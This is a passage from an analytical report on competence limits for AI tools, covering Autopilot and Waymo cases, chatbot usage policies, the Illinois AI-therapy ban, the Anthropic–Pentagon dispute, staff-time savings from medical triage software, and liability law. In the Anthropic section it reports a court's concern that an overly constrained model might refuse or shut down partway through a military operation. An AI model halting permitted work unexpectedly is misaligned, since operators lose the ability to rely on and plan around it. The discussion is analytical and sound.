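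Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The appeal was still pending, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the website Electrek.

The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. A restriction based on road type would have kept Autosteer off at that spot, but McGee might have reached for the phone anyway, so it might not have prevented the crash. In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States. It now promotes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), another Level 2 system, which it intends for city streets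 as well as highways, but the driver is still responsible for watching the road.

A driverless taxi has no driver to keep it within its domain, so the operator has to enforce the limits. Waymo, the largest American operator, doesn't accept trips outside its mapped service areas and pauses service in severe weather. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars required companies to describe the domain and certify that their cars could not drive themselves outside it.

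Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and reported about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company did the study itself, but using the same cities made the comparison fairer. The result doesn't show how the cars would perform on icy mountain roads, where Waymo doesn't let them drive.

Mapping doesn't prevent mistakes inside the domain. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars in Austin passed stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 junctions without working lights, but some stopped and requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars blocked the streets until Waymo paused the service. Requesting confirmation in uncertain cases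 was right, but Waymo had too few people to respond. The skin network could overwhelm its dermatologists in the same way if a faulty camera sent them a week's photographs at once.

### Usage policies, age checks and a ban on AI therapy

Developers of general chat models set many of their limits in usage policies, which users accept when they open an account. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids using its models to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some people thought this meant ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, but Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. The company launched ChatGPT Health less than three months later.

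OpenAI based this limit on which professions require a licence, with no visible use of test results. The policy therefore doesn't separate the textbook emergencies that ChatGPT Health handled well from the less obvious ones that it handled badly. In ISO 14971's ranking of risk controls, a usage policy counts as information for users. Developers also scan conversations and suspend accounts, but this works better against misuse than against incompetence. Software may detect a request for help with a crime, but it can't easily distinguish a nurse checking a dose from a patient guessing one.

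Anthropic's September 2025 policy gives more of the responsibility to companies that build consumer products with its models. In law, health care and several other fields, a qualified professional must review the output before it reaches the consumer, and the company offering the product must disclose that it uses AI. This review resembles the dermatologist's review for adults with darker skin. The skin network can check whether its own dermatologists have signed off, but Anthropic has to rely largely on its customers to arrange the review.

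Age limits are harder to enforce online than in a hospital because a chat service has no medical records. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users are under 18, using signals such as account age and the times of day a user is active. Users classified as minors get a more restricted version, and adults can correct a mistake by verifying their age.

Estimates like these err in both directions. Suppose a service has a million users and 10% of them are minors. If its software catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it restricts 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and misses 10,000 minors. A third of the people it restricts are adults, who must submit a photograph or an identity document to get full access. These numbers are invented, but any service with far more adults than minors will face a similar trade-off. OpenAI's check is also meant mainly to protect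 teenagers from harmful content, and it doesn't show whether the model's medical answers are any good for them.

In August 2025, Illinois outlawed using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work and, with safeguards, for tasks such as keeping records. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or write a treatment plan that they haven't reviewed. The state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

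The Illinois ban applies to every model, however well it performs. Researchers at Dartmouth tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot in a randomised trial with 210 adults, published in 2025. Users' symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more than those of people on a waiting list. The trial was short and staff monitored the conversations, so it would not justify letting the chatbot work alone, which would be illegal in Illinois even with much stronger evidence.

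The law also exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A company that sells an AI therapist clearly breaks the law, but the maker of a general chatbot may not, even if someone talks to it about depression every night. Some makers of therapy apps blocked users in Illinois, so the ban may push people from products built for mental health towards general chatbots with less evidence behind them. But the ban is simple and keeps a licensed person responsible for each patient. If the legislature let the licensing department approve tools that had passed a good trial, the ban would become a competence limit.

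### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in January 2026 the department asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused.

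Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), objects to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. A more accurate model would, if anything, strengthen that objection. On weapons, he writes that current models are "simply not reliable enough", accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and says that the department turned down an offer of joint research on reliability. Only the weapons limit is about competence, and better evidence could in principle remove it.

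The statement gives no error rate, test or performance floor, so the department can't tell what result would satisfy Anthropic, which would presumably be the judge. With the skin network, a dermatologist stays in charge wherever the evidence is missing. The same rule would put the burden of proof on whoever wants a model to choose targets on its own.

The government's main argument is about who should decide. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, not a technology company. Emil Michael, an under secretary, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

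The Defense Department has its own competence rules for autonomous weapons. Its 2023 directive requires realistic testing, review by senior officials, and designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, so "any lawful use" is not the only limit on what the military may do with a model. But the department itself decides whether the weapons it buys and uses have passed, whereas a hospital buying a diagnostic device can usually rely on the FDA to have examined it first.

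The government punished Anthropic for holding to its limits. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the company labelled a supply-chain risk. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI made a deal with the department within hours of the punishment. Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

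The courts have reached different conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes her finding that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that Hegseth had acted within his authority and rejected the claim of retaliation.

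Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Makers following ISO 14971 look for this kind of risk when they add a safeguard. It is most serious when a model might refuse partway through an operation. If a contract rules out a use from the start, as Anthropic's two limits did, commanders can plan around it. But a contract can't settle every borderline case in advance, and a model trained to avoid the forbidden uses could still misjudge one.

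Neither case requires a court to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

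## How much of the promised saving survives

The vendor promised to cut dermatologists' time from 10 minutes per referral to 1, saving the hospital network 1,500 hours a year. The excluded groups, the declined photographs and the eligibility checks each reduce that saving.

### The net saving per referral

Let c be coverage, counted here as the share of all referrals that the tool handles. Staff used to spend a minutes on each of those referrals and now spend m. They spend b minutes on each of the others, as they did before, and g minutes checking the eligibility of every referral. The average referral took ca + (1 − c)b minutes before the tool arrived and takes cm + (1 − c)b + g minutes now. Subtracting the second from the first gives

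net saving per referral = c(a − m) − g.

In the network, 7,000 of the 10,000 referrals are eligible. The tool declines 15% of those and handles the other 5,950, so c is 0.595. These are mostly the easier lesions, on which dermatologists used to spend 8 minutes each. Suppose m is the vendor's figure of 1 minute, and a nurse needs 1 minute per referral to measure skin tone and record the body site. The saving is 0.595 × (8 − 1) − 1, or about 3.2 minutes per referral. That is 32% of the original 10 minutes, compared with the promised 90%.

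| Step | Minutes saved per referral | Hours saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's promise | 9.0 | 1,500 |
| The tool handles only 59.5% of referrals | 5.4 | 893 |
| Those referrals used to take 8 minutes, not 10 | 4.2 | 694 |
| Every referral needs a 1-minute check | 3.2 | 528 |

The formula gives a nurse's minute the same weight as a dermatologist's. Dermatologists get back 694 hours, while nurses work 167 hours more. If dermatologists are the scarce staff, the 32% figure understates the benefit.

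The tool breaks even when coverage, c, equals g / (a − m), which here is one seventh, or about 14%. Below that, the checks take more time than the tool saves. If the check took 3 minutes per referral, the break-even coverage would rise to 43%. At a little over 4 minutes, the network would save no time.

### The harder cases stay behind

All 10,000 referrals used to take 100,000 minutes, and the 5,950 that the tool now handles took 47,600 of those. The other 4,050 therefore take 52,400 minutes, an average of 12.9 each. A manager who keeps 41% of the dermatologists' hours because 41% of the referrals are left will be short of staff, since those referrals need 52% of the hours. A dermatologist who used to get through six referrals an hour will manage fewer than five, which could be mistaken for a lack of effort.

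Breast screening in Germany provides real figures for this effect. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists still read them all, averaging 39 seconds on the tagged ones and 67 seconds on the rest. Skipping the tagged examinations would have cut the number they read by 57% but their reading time by only about 43%. That 43% may overstate or understate the saving at other clinics, because these radiologists could see the tags and may have read faster as a result.

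Time per case may also rise once the easy cases are gone. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, warn that radiologists left with only complex or subtle X-rays may tire more and make more errors. Radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may also forget what one looks like. Nash and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that radiologists keep receiving a random selection of normal X-rays, which would also allow an audit of the software. If dermatologists in the skin network read 10% of the referrals the tool handles, at 8 minutes each, they would spend 79 hours a year on them, or 15% of the net saving.

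### Reporting normal chest X-rays

Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, estimated what would happen if software reported normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. They collected two weeks of X-rays from two Dutch hospitals in October 2016 and had 2,080 after removing repeat examinations and images from elsewhere. They did not run the software on 410 of these, which were bedside, children's or incomplete X-rays. Three chest radiologists classified the remaining 1,670, and the researchers compared two thresholds for calling an X-ray normal.

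| | Cautious threshold | Vendor's default |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays the software called normal | 314 | 753 |
| Share of the 1,670 eligible X-rays | 18.8% | 45.1% |
| Share of all 2,080 X-rays | 15.1% | 36.2% |
| Urgent findings among those called normal | 4 | 28 |

The cautious threshold identified 53% of the normal X-rays, but only 29% of the eligible X-rays were normal, so the tool removed less than a sixth of the X-rays from the workload. Schalekamp and colleagues add that the saving in hours would be smaller still, because normal X-rays are the quickest to read. The default threshold would have more than doubled the saving, but with seven times as many missed urgent findings. It was poorly suited to this task because the vendor had designed it to detect abnormalities, not to clear normal X-rays.

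A Danish study of ChestLink, a product built for this purpose, found an even smaller share. According to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, the software confidently identified 120 of 429 normal X-rays, or 28%, but these made up only 7.8% of all X-rays in the study. Its maker, Oxipit, says ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. That may be true in a clinic with healthier patients, but a hospital like the Danish ones should expect about half of the 15%.

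Fully automatic reporting currently saves nothing in the United Kingdom because, as Nash and colleagues explain, the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report. Software can still save time under those rules. In a 2026 study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, radiologists started from a report drafted by AI, and their median time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for normal chest X-rays and from 2 minutes to 32 seconds for all X-rays. This arrangement reduces m for nearly every case, whereas ChestLink eliminates it for a few. However, 12 seconds may be too short for a radiologist to notice that the draft is wrong.

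### One reader instead of two

The Swedish MASAI trial reduced readings by 44% by giving fewer mammograms a second reading. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only those scoring 10 got a second reader. Ordinary Swedish screening uses two readers for every mammogram, so cutting second readings can save at most half of all readings, and the trial came close to that.

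This saving is only worth having if the single reader doesn't miss more cancers. To check this, the trial counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. In the final results, published in January 2026, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports. The trial met its goal of showing that the AI strategy was not meaningfully worse. The 12% difference in the AI's favour is encouraging, but the trial did not establish that it was more than chance.

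MASAI combined a high c in the formula with a modest gain per case. Its result depended on there being a second reader to remove. The skin network has only one dermatologist per referral, so it can't copy the design without letting the tool act alone.

### DERM in the NHS

DERM's estimated saving shrinks when ineligible lesions are included. NICE's external assessors estimated that DERM, acting alone, could roughly halve the number of eligible lesions that go on to a dermatologist in the urgent pathway. But about a quarter of lesions are not eligible, so the reduction across all lesions would be about 37.5%. NHS England's estimate is somewhat lower, at around 30% of cases that DERM could discharge from the pathway.

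Dermatologists who work from photographs without DERM also discharge many patients. In one study in a working service, DERM correctly cleared 73.3% of lesions that were not cancer, and the dermatologists cleared 71.9%. In another, DERM cleared only 45.0%, while dermatologists who saw the patients in person cleared 77.4%. The company's own economic model used 42%, based on DERM's performance in use.

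These differences matter because a dermatologist reviews every lesion that DERM flags. The running example assumed that flagged lesions go straight to biopsy, which put m at 1 minute. If a dermatologist instead spends the usual 8 minutes on each flagged lesion and the tool clears 70% of benign lesions, m rises to 3.2 minutes and the net saving falls from 32% to 18%. If the tool clears only 42%, m rises to 5.1 minutes and the saving falls to 7%.

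A second reader can remove much of the remaining saving. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40–50% of DERM's proposed discharges. If DERM proposed discharging 30% of cases, only 15–18% would be discharged, and a second reader would still have spent time on the full 30%. Some of those reversals may have been overcautious. NHS England suggests that hospitals consider starting with a second reader and dropping this step once they are confident in how the tool works locally, so a new site should not budget for the full saving in its first year.

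Some of the work only moves to another waiting list. DERM recognises a handful of benign conditions, and a patient cleared of cancer may still need a dermatologist for something else, such as an inflammatory disease. NICE's clinical experts doubted that capacity would grow if many patients moved from the urgent list to the routine one. NICE concluded it was unclear whether DERM would free up dermatologists, and asked for more evidence.

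Sending patients with black or brown skin to a clinician is the limit on DERM that raises the hardest ethical questions, but Skin Analytics, DERM's maker, says the rule affects so few people that overall performance hardly changes. Studies excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions for reasons such as hair, body site or nails. A hospital that wants to recover lost savings would gain more from validating the tool on some of those lesions than from dropping clinician review for patients with darker skin.

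### What a declined case costs

The formula assumes that a case the tool declines takes no longer than it did before, but Google's experience in Thailand shows that this can be wrong. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for one to read their photographs. Google's system could detect diabetic eye disease in less than ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses using it at 11 clinics, and found that the system's image-quality standards did not suit conditions there.

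*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article on the study, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Some spent time retaking or editing rejected images. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, and nurses thought some of those visits were unnecessary. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours. But another nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, did very well with the tool.

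A later trial went better but still referred many patients. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work, and had almost the same rate of false alarms. It referred 31.5% of patients because of signs of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the system saved them no reading time during the trial.

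This extra time reduces the saving by a further dr, where d is the share of all referrals that the tool declines and r is the extra time each declined referral takes. The skin tool declines 1,050 referrals a year. If a nurse spends two extra minutes on each trying to take a better photograph, the network loses 35 hours a year. That is tolerable, but a clinic with poor lighting could lose far more.

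Outside medicine, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer service AI agent that automated 80.8% of the work in a controlled test. In the first four full weeks after launch, it automated an average of between 84.4% and 87.8%, leaving roughly 12–16% to people. Customer ratings held steady at about 4.1. In the test, expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the consultations they assessed, compared with 25.9% in the control group. They found critical errors in 0.7% of a separate sample.

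When coverage is that high, any time or quality lost by handing chats over to people matters little, but at low coverage it can determine whether the tool is worth having. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which people took over chats that the AI couldn't finish. Chats that exceeded the AI's technical abilities lasted 19.1% longer than comparable chats that people handled from the start, but quality didn't suffer. When a person stepped in because the customer had become frustrated or sceptical, the chat lasted 40.8% longer and the service was worse.

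These estimates assume that all chats would take staff about the same time to handle, and that staff bear the whole delay. A company that automates 85% of chats, with a 19.1% time penalty on the rest, saves 82% of staff time. If it automates only 20%, it saves 5%, and if the penalty is 40.8%, it uses 13% more staff time than without the AI. An operator with low coverage should therefore identify unsuitable cases before the AI starts on them. The skin network's eligibility check does this, which helps justify the minute it takes.

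### How headline figures hide the exclusions

Most misleading savings claims are accurate statements about the wrong group of cases. In the Danish study, the same 120 X-rays were 28% of the normal X-rays and 7.8% of all the X-rays the software analysed, and a salesperson can quote either figure. Researchers also confuse the two groups. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, the review that put the average share of X-rays sorted without a radiologist at 42.3%, lists 28% for the Danish study and 53% for the Dutch one. Both are shares of the normal X-rays, and as shares of all the X-rays analysed they should be about 8% and 19%. The review calls its average weighted, but 42.3% is the plain mean of its 12 figures, so a set of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million.

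Leaving out the declined cases has a similar effect. An earlier Thai evaluation of software for diabetic eye disease, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 images, all of them gradable. This was common practice; *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies left ungradable images out of their results. If a system grades 95% of gradable images correctly but a fifth of all images are ungradable, only 76% of patients get a correct answer.

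Operators can also count a case as handled when nobody has dealt with it yet. In July 2025 the US Social Security Administration said that automated services or the offer of a callback handled 90% of calls to its national phone line, but a person still has to make each callback. Government Executive (2025) reported that the agency was at the same time moving 500 field office staff to answer those phones. The agency's inspector general later found that about 25 million calls in the 2025 fiscal year ended without service, because callers hung up, got a busy signal or missed the callback. The agency's waiting times left out all of these calls, according to Fox News' *OIG report shows major turnaround*. Even so, automation handled nearly 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 the year before.

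The choice of comparison can also make a saving look larger. *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) gives estimates that DERM returns £2.30 for every £1 spent and saves £86 per case. NICE thought DERM could be good value compared with in-person appointments, but was less sure about hospitals where dermatologists already work from photographs. Those hospitals have already made part of the saving.

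A buyer can avoid most of these traps by asking for total staff time per referral before and after the tool was introduced. The total has to include all the staff involved and everyone referred, including patients the tool excluded or declined.

### When the target comes first

Suppose the network's finance director would accept a saving of 50% instead of the 90%. The tool would then have to save another 1.8 minutes per referral, or about 18,350 minutes a year. Referrals that still go to dermatologists take 12.9 minutes on average, and moving one to the tool saves 11.9 minutes. If the tool answered all 1,050 photographs it now declines, the network would save about 12,500 more minutes and still miss the target. To reach it, managers would also have to use the tool for nearly 500 patients from the excluded groups, or cut the eligibility check.

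Judging limits only by the time saved also favours loosening the wrong ones. The tool saves 7 minutes on each case it already handles, but it would save nearly 12 on each remaining case because those cases are harder. Automation would therefore save the most time on the patients for whom there is the least evidence that the tool works. The harm from loosening a limit is also harder to see than the benefit, because the hours saved appear in the next month's figures while a missed cancer may take years to be discovered.

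In the Dutch X-ray study, moving just one threshold would have raised the saving from 15% to 36%, so the network should fix its limits before it calculates the saving. If the finance director needs a coverage floor, it should be well below the maximum coverage the tool can support, because a floor near that maximum takes far more data to certify.

### Narrow uses that pay

A small saving per case can still be worthwhile if there are enough cases. Some of the work, such as writing the label, testing each software update and reading the logs, is the same whatever the volume. If this work took the skin network 300 hours a year, it would take up more than half of the 528 hours saved. A network with ten times as many referrals would save about 5,275 hours and spend the same 300.

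The best narrow uses also cover a large share of cases within their niche. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania performs 110,000 chest X-rays a year and uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. Even at the Dutch study's 15%, and two minutes per X-ray, the clinic would save about 550 hours a year. The share is probably higher, because most people who have these check-ups are healthy. In the chest X-ray review, software sorted 54.8% of X-rays in a live Russian screening programme and 71.5% of 1.3 million taken at visa centres in the United Arab Emirates.

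However, high coverage alone is weak evidence that the software is accurate. The highest coverage in the review, 99.8%, comes from an Indian study in which the software classified a third of the abnormal X-rays as normal, by the reviewers' calculation. At the visa centres, the share was about 4%.

A well-chosen niche also reduces g, because patients arrive already sorted. Everyone at a visa centre has come for the same examination, so staff have little to check. The skin network could get part of this benefit if its booking system automatically excluded children and nail lesions. Nurses would then measure skin tone for 8,500 patients instead of 10,000, saving another 25 hours. If family doctors recorded everything the check needs on the referral form, and the nurses' part of the check took 12 seconds, the net saving would rise from 32% to 40% without admitting any more patients to the tool.

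At DERM's list price of £30 per referral, the network would pay £210,000 a year to run the tool on its 7,000 eligible patients, or about £400 for each hour saved. That is expensive if the tool saves only a dermatologist's time at a screen, but it may be good value if each cleared lesion also avoids an in-person appointment, which requires a room, a nurse and a place on a waiting list.

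## Who bears the risk that remains

The network benefits from the time the skin tool saves, while patients are harmed by the cancers that the tool and the dermatologists still miss. Limiting the tool's use changes who decides on each referral, and therefore whom a patient can hold responsible for a wrong decision.

### Following the 10,000 referrals

At the cancer rates used earlier, the network's referrals include about 270 cancers a year, 210 of them in adults with lighter skin. Suppose the tool declines the photographs of 60 of those 210. As before, dermatologists miss 10% of the cancers they see and the tool misses 3%.

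| Referrals a year | Cancers | Missed before | Missed now | Who answered for a miss before | Who answers now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,950 handled by the tool | 150 | 15 | 4.5 | Dermatologist and network | Network, for letting the tool clear lesions; vendor, if the tool is defective |
| 1,050 declined by the tool | 60 | 6 | 6 | Dermatologist and network | Dermatologist and network |
| 3,000 excluded | 60 | 6 | 6 | Dermatologist and network | Dermatologist and network; perhaps the vendor, if the tool answers a case it shouldn't |

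Missed cancers fall from 27 a year to 16.5, and the whole improvement goes to patients whose lesions the tool handles.

Even that may be too generous. Dermatologists probably miss fewer than 10% of the easy cancers and more than 10% of the hard ones. If they used to find 95% of the cancers in the first row, they missed 7.5 there and 19.5 in the other two rows. Total misses would fall only from 27 to 24. Dermatologists would appear to do worse, missing one cancer in about every 210 lesions they read instead of one in 370, although their work had not changed.

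### Patients on both sides of the limit

Excluded patients keep the old care, including its old miss rate. Whether that care gets slower depends on what the network does with the dermatologist hours it frees. If it used some of them for the remaining patients, those patients would wait less. But if it cut dermatologists' hours in line with the number of referrals, it would be about 200 hours short, and about 920 patients would still be waiting at the end of the first year. Nearly three-quarters of them would come from the excluded groups.

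Patients who go without an AI tool because it fails in their group, or is unproven there, would struggle to win damages for not having had it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, which would have picked up storm warnings, although radios were not yet standard on tugs. A hospital could likewise become liable for failing to use a tool that clearly outperforms its doctors. But a label stating that the tool fails or is unproven in the patient's group would be a strong defence.

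The patients whom the tool handles bear the risk of its accepted error rate. It misses cancer in 4.5 patients a year, and those patients may have nobody to sue, because no dermatologist saw the lesion, the network followed the label, and the tool performed as the vendor said it would. Under the label, patients are also expected to come back if a cleared lesion changes, so they are partly responsible for catching the mistake.

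One remedy is to compensate patients without proof of fault, as the United States has done since 1988 for injuries from childhood vaccines, using a small tax on each dose. If the vendor had to pay £100,000 for each missed cancer, the total of £450,000 a year would come to about £76 for every lesion the tool handled, while DERM's list price is £30 per referral. The vendor would pay for every miss, whereas dermatologists pay only for careless ones. It would also earn nothing extra when the tool found cancers that a dermatologist would have missed, so it might withdraw a product that helps patients on balance. Full compensation would therefore need public money or a much higher price.

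### Clinicians as a crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A dermatologist who reviews the tool's results for 1,500 patients with darker skin could end up in this position. If the network gives her the full time for each lesion, she can catch many of the tool's mistakes, and it is fair to hold her responsible for doing so. If it gives her 30 seconds, her signature mainly identifies someone for a patient to sue.

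When software drafts doctors' notes, the doctor's review can be cursory. Stummer, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned by design* that a family doctor signs the record and so faces liability for anything the software invents. They cite a Swedish evaluation in which the median editing time was 93 seconds and did not fall with continued use. The system recorded no editing time for 138,196 of the 236,153 notes. Doctors may have used those notes unread, edited them elsewhere or thrown them away.

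Disagreeing with the software also carries legal risk for doctors. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors considered cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI was wrong tended to make them more lenient toward the radiologist, which gives doctors a reason to want error rates printed on the label.

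Sometimes the operator shares the fault. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Accident investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash, but they also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

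The US federal rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms also requires doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such harm, according to the American Medical Association, which opposed that part of the rule. Doctors need a tool's results by group to do this, but ONC is dropping its 31 source attributes, so they may lose much of that information while the duty remains.

### What drug law does to a stated limit

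A drug maker normally has a duty to warn the people its product might hurt. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states follow, the maker of a prescription drug meets that duty by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides what to pass on. Courts have also applied the doctrine to many medical devices.

The doctrine would fit the tool's use on darker skin, where the vendor tells the network that performance is not established and a dermatologist decides what to do with each result. It fits use on lighter skin badly, because the tool clears those patients with no doctor involved. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law, calls for a direct warning to patients when the maker has reason to know that health professionals won't be able to reduce the risk.

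A vendor has an incentive to write "a clinician must review every result" on the label, whether or not any clinician will have time to, because that requirement puts a learned intermediary between the vendor and the patient.

Doctors who ignore labels can also strengthen the maker's defence. A patient who proves that a warning was inadequate must usually also prove that a better one would have changed the doctor's decision. With a drug like cisapride, which many doctors kept prescribing against its label, a maker could plausibly argue that a better warning would have made no difference. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), California's Supreme Court ruled that patients can instead show that a reasonable person in their position would have refused the treatment if the doctor had passed on a stronger warning.

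Off-label use shifts more of the risk to the doctor, and how much more depends on the state. Minnesota's Supreme Court held in *Mulder v. Parke Davis* (1970) that departing from a drug maker's recommendations can by itself be enough evidence of negligence unless the doctor rebuts it. Utah's Supreme Court held in *Ramon v. Farr* (1989) that the package insert is only one piece of evidence about proper care. If a clinic used the skin tool on a child and missed a melanoma, the label would count more heavily against the clinic in Minnesota than in Utah.

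A maker can still be liable if it knew about an off-label use and failed to warn about it, and prosecutors can act if it promoted that use. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle several cases, and pleaded guilty to charges that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18, for whom the FDA had never approved it. A vendor would be taking a similar risk if it labels its skin tool "not established" for children but its sales staff talk to customers about using it in paediatric clinics.

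Federal approval can shield a device maker from liability almost completely. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a doctor used a balloon catheter in a patient whose artery condition the label ruled out, and inflated it beyond the labelled pressure until it burst. The US Supreme Court barred the patient's claims against the maker because the catheter had passed the FDA's strictest review and state law could not impose different requirements. But most AI devices reach the market through less strict review, and patients harmed by them can bring more claims.

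### Contracts and disclaimers

A vendor's contract with a hospital can shift more risk away from the vendor than the label does. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a case that reached Alabama's Supreme Court, a wrongful-death suit over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence, to which the patient was not a party, left final medical decisions to doctors.

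An indemnification clause shifts risk more directly, because one party promises to cover the other's legal costs and damages. If the skin network signs one in the vendor's favour and a patient successfully sues the vendor, the network pays. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October 2026 framework on AI liability targets vendors' indemnification clauses. A large hospital chain can refuse such a clause, but a small clinic often has to accept it.

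Disclaimers to consumers protect the developer less. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers, accepts the FDA's view that an instruction is still an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added. In ChatGPT Health, such a notice would ask users to seek care after the tool had told many of them that they didn't urgently need it.

Courts have not settled how much a notice reduces a company's liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The company had displayed notices that its characters' statements were made up. It agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether those notices were enough. California has, since January 2026, barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

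### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it harder for a developer to rely on a label to avoid liability. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date.

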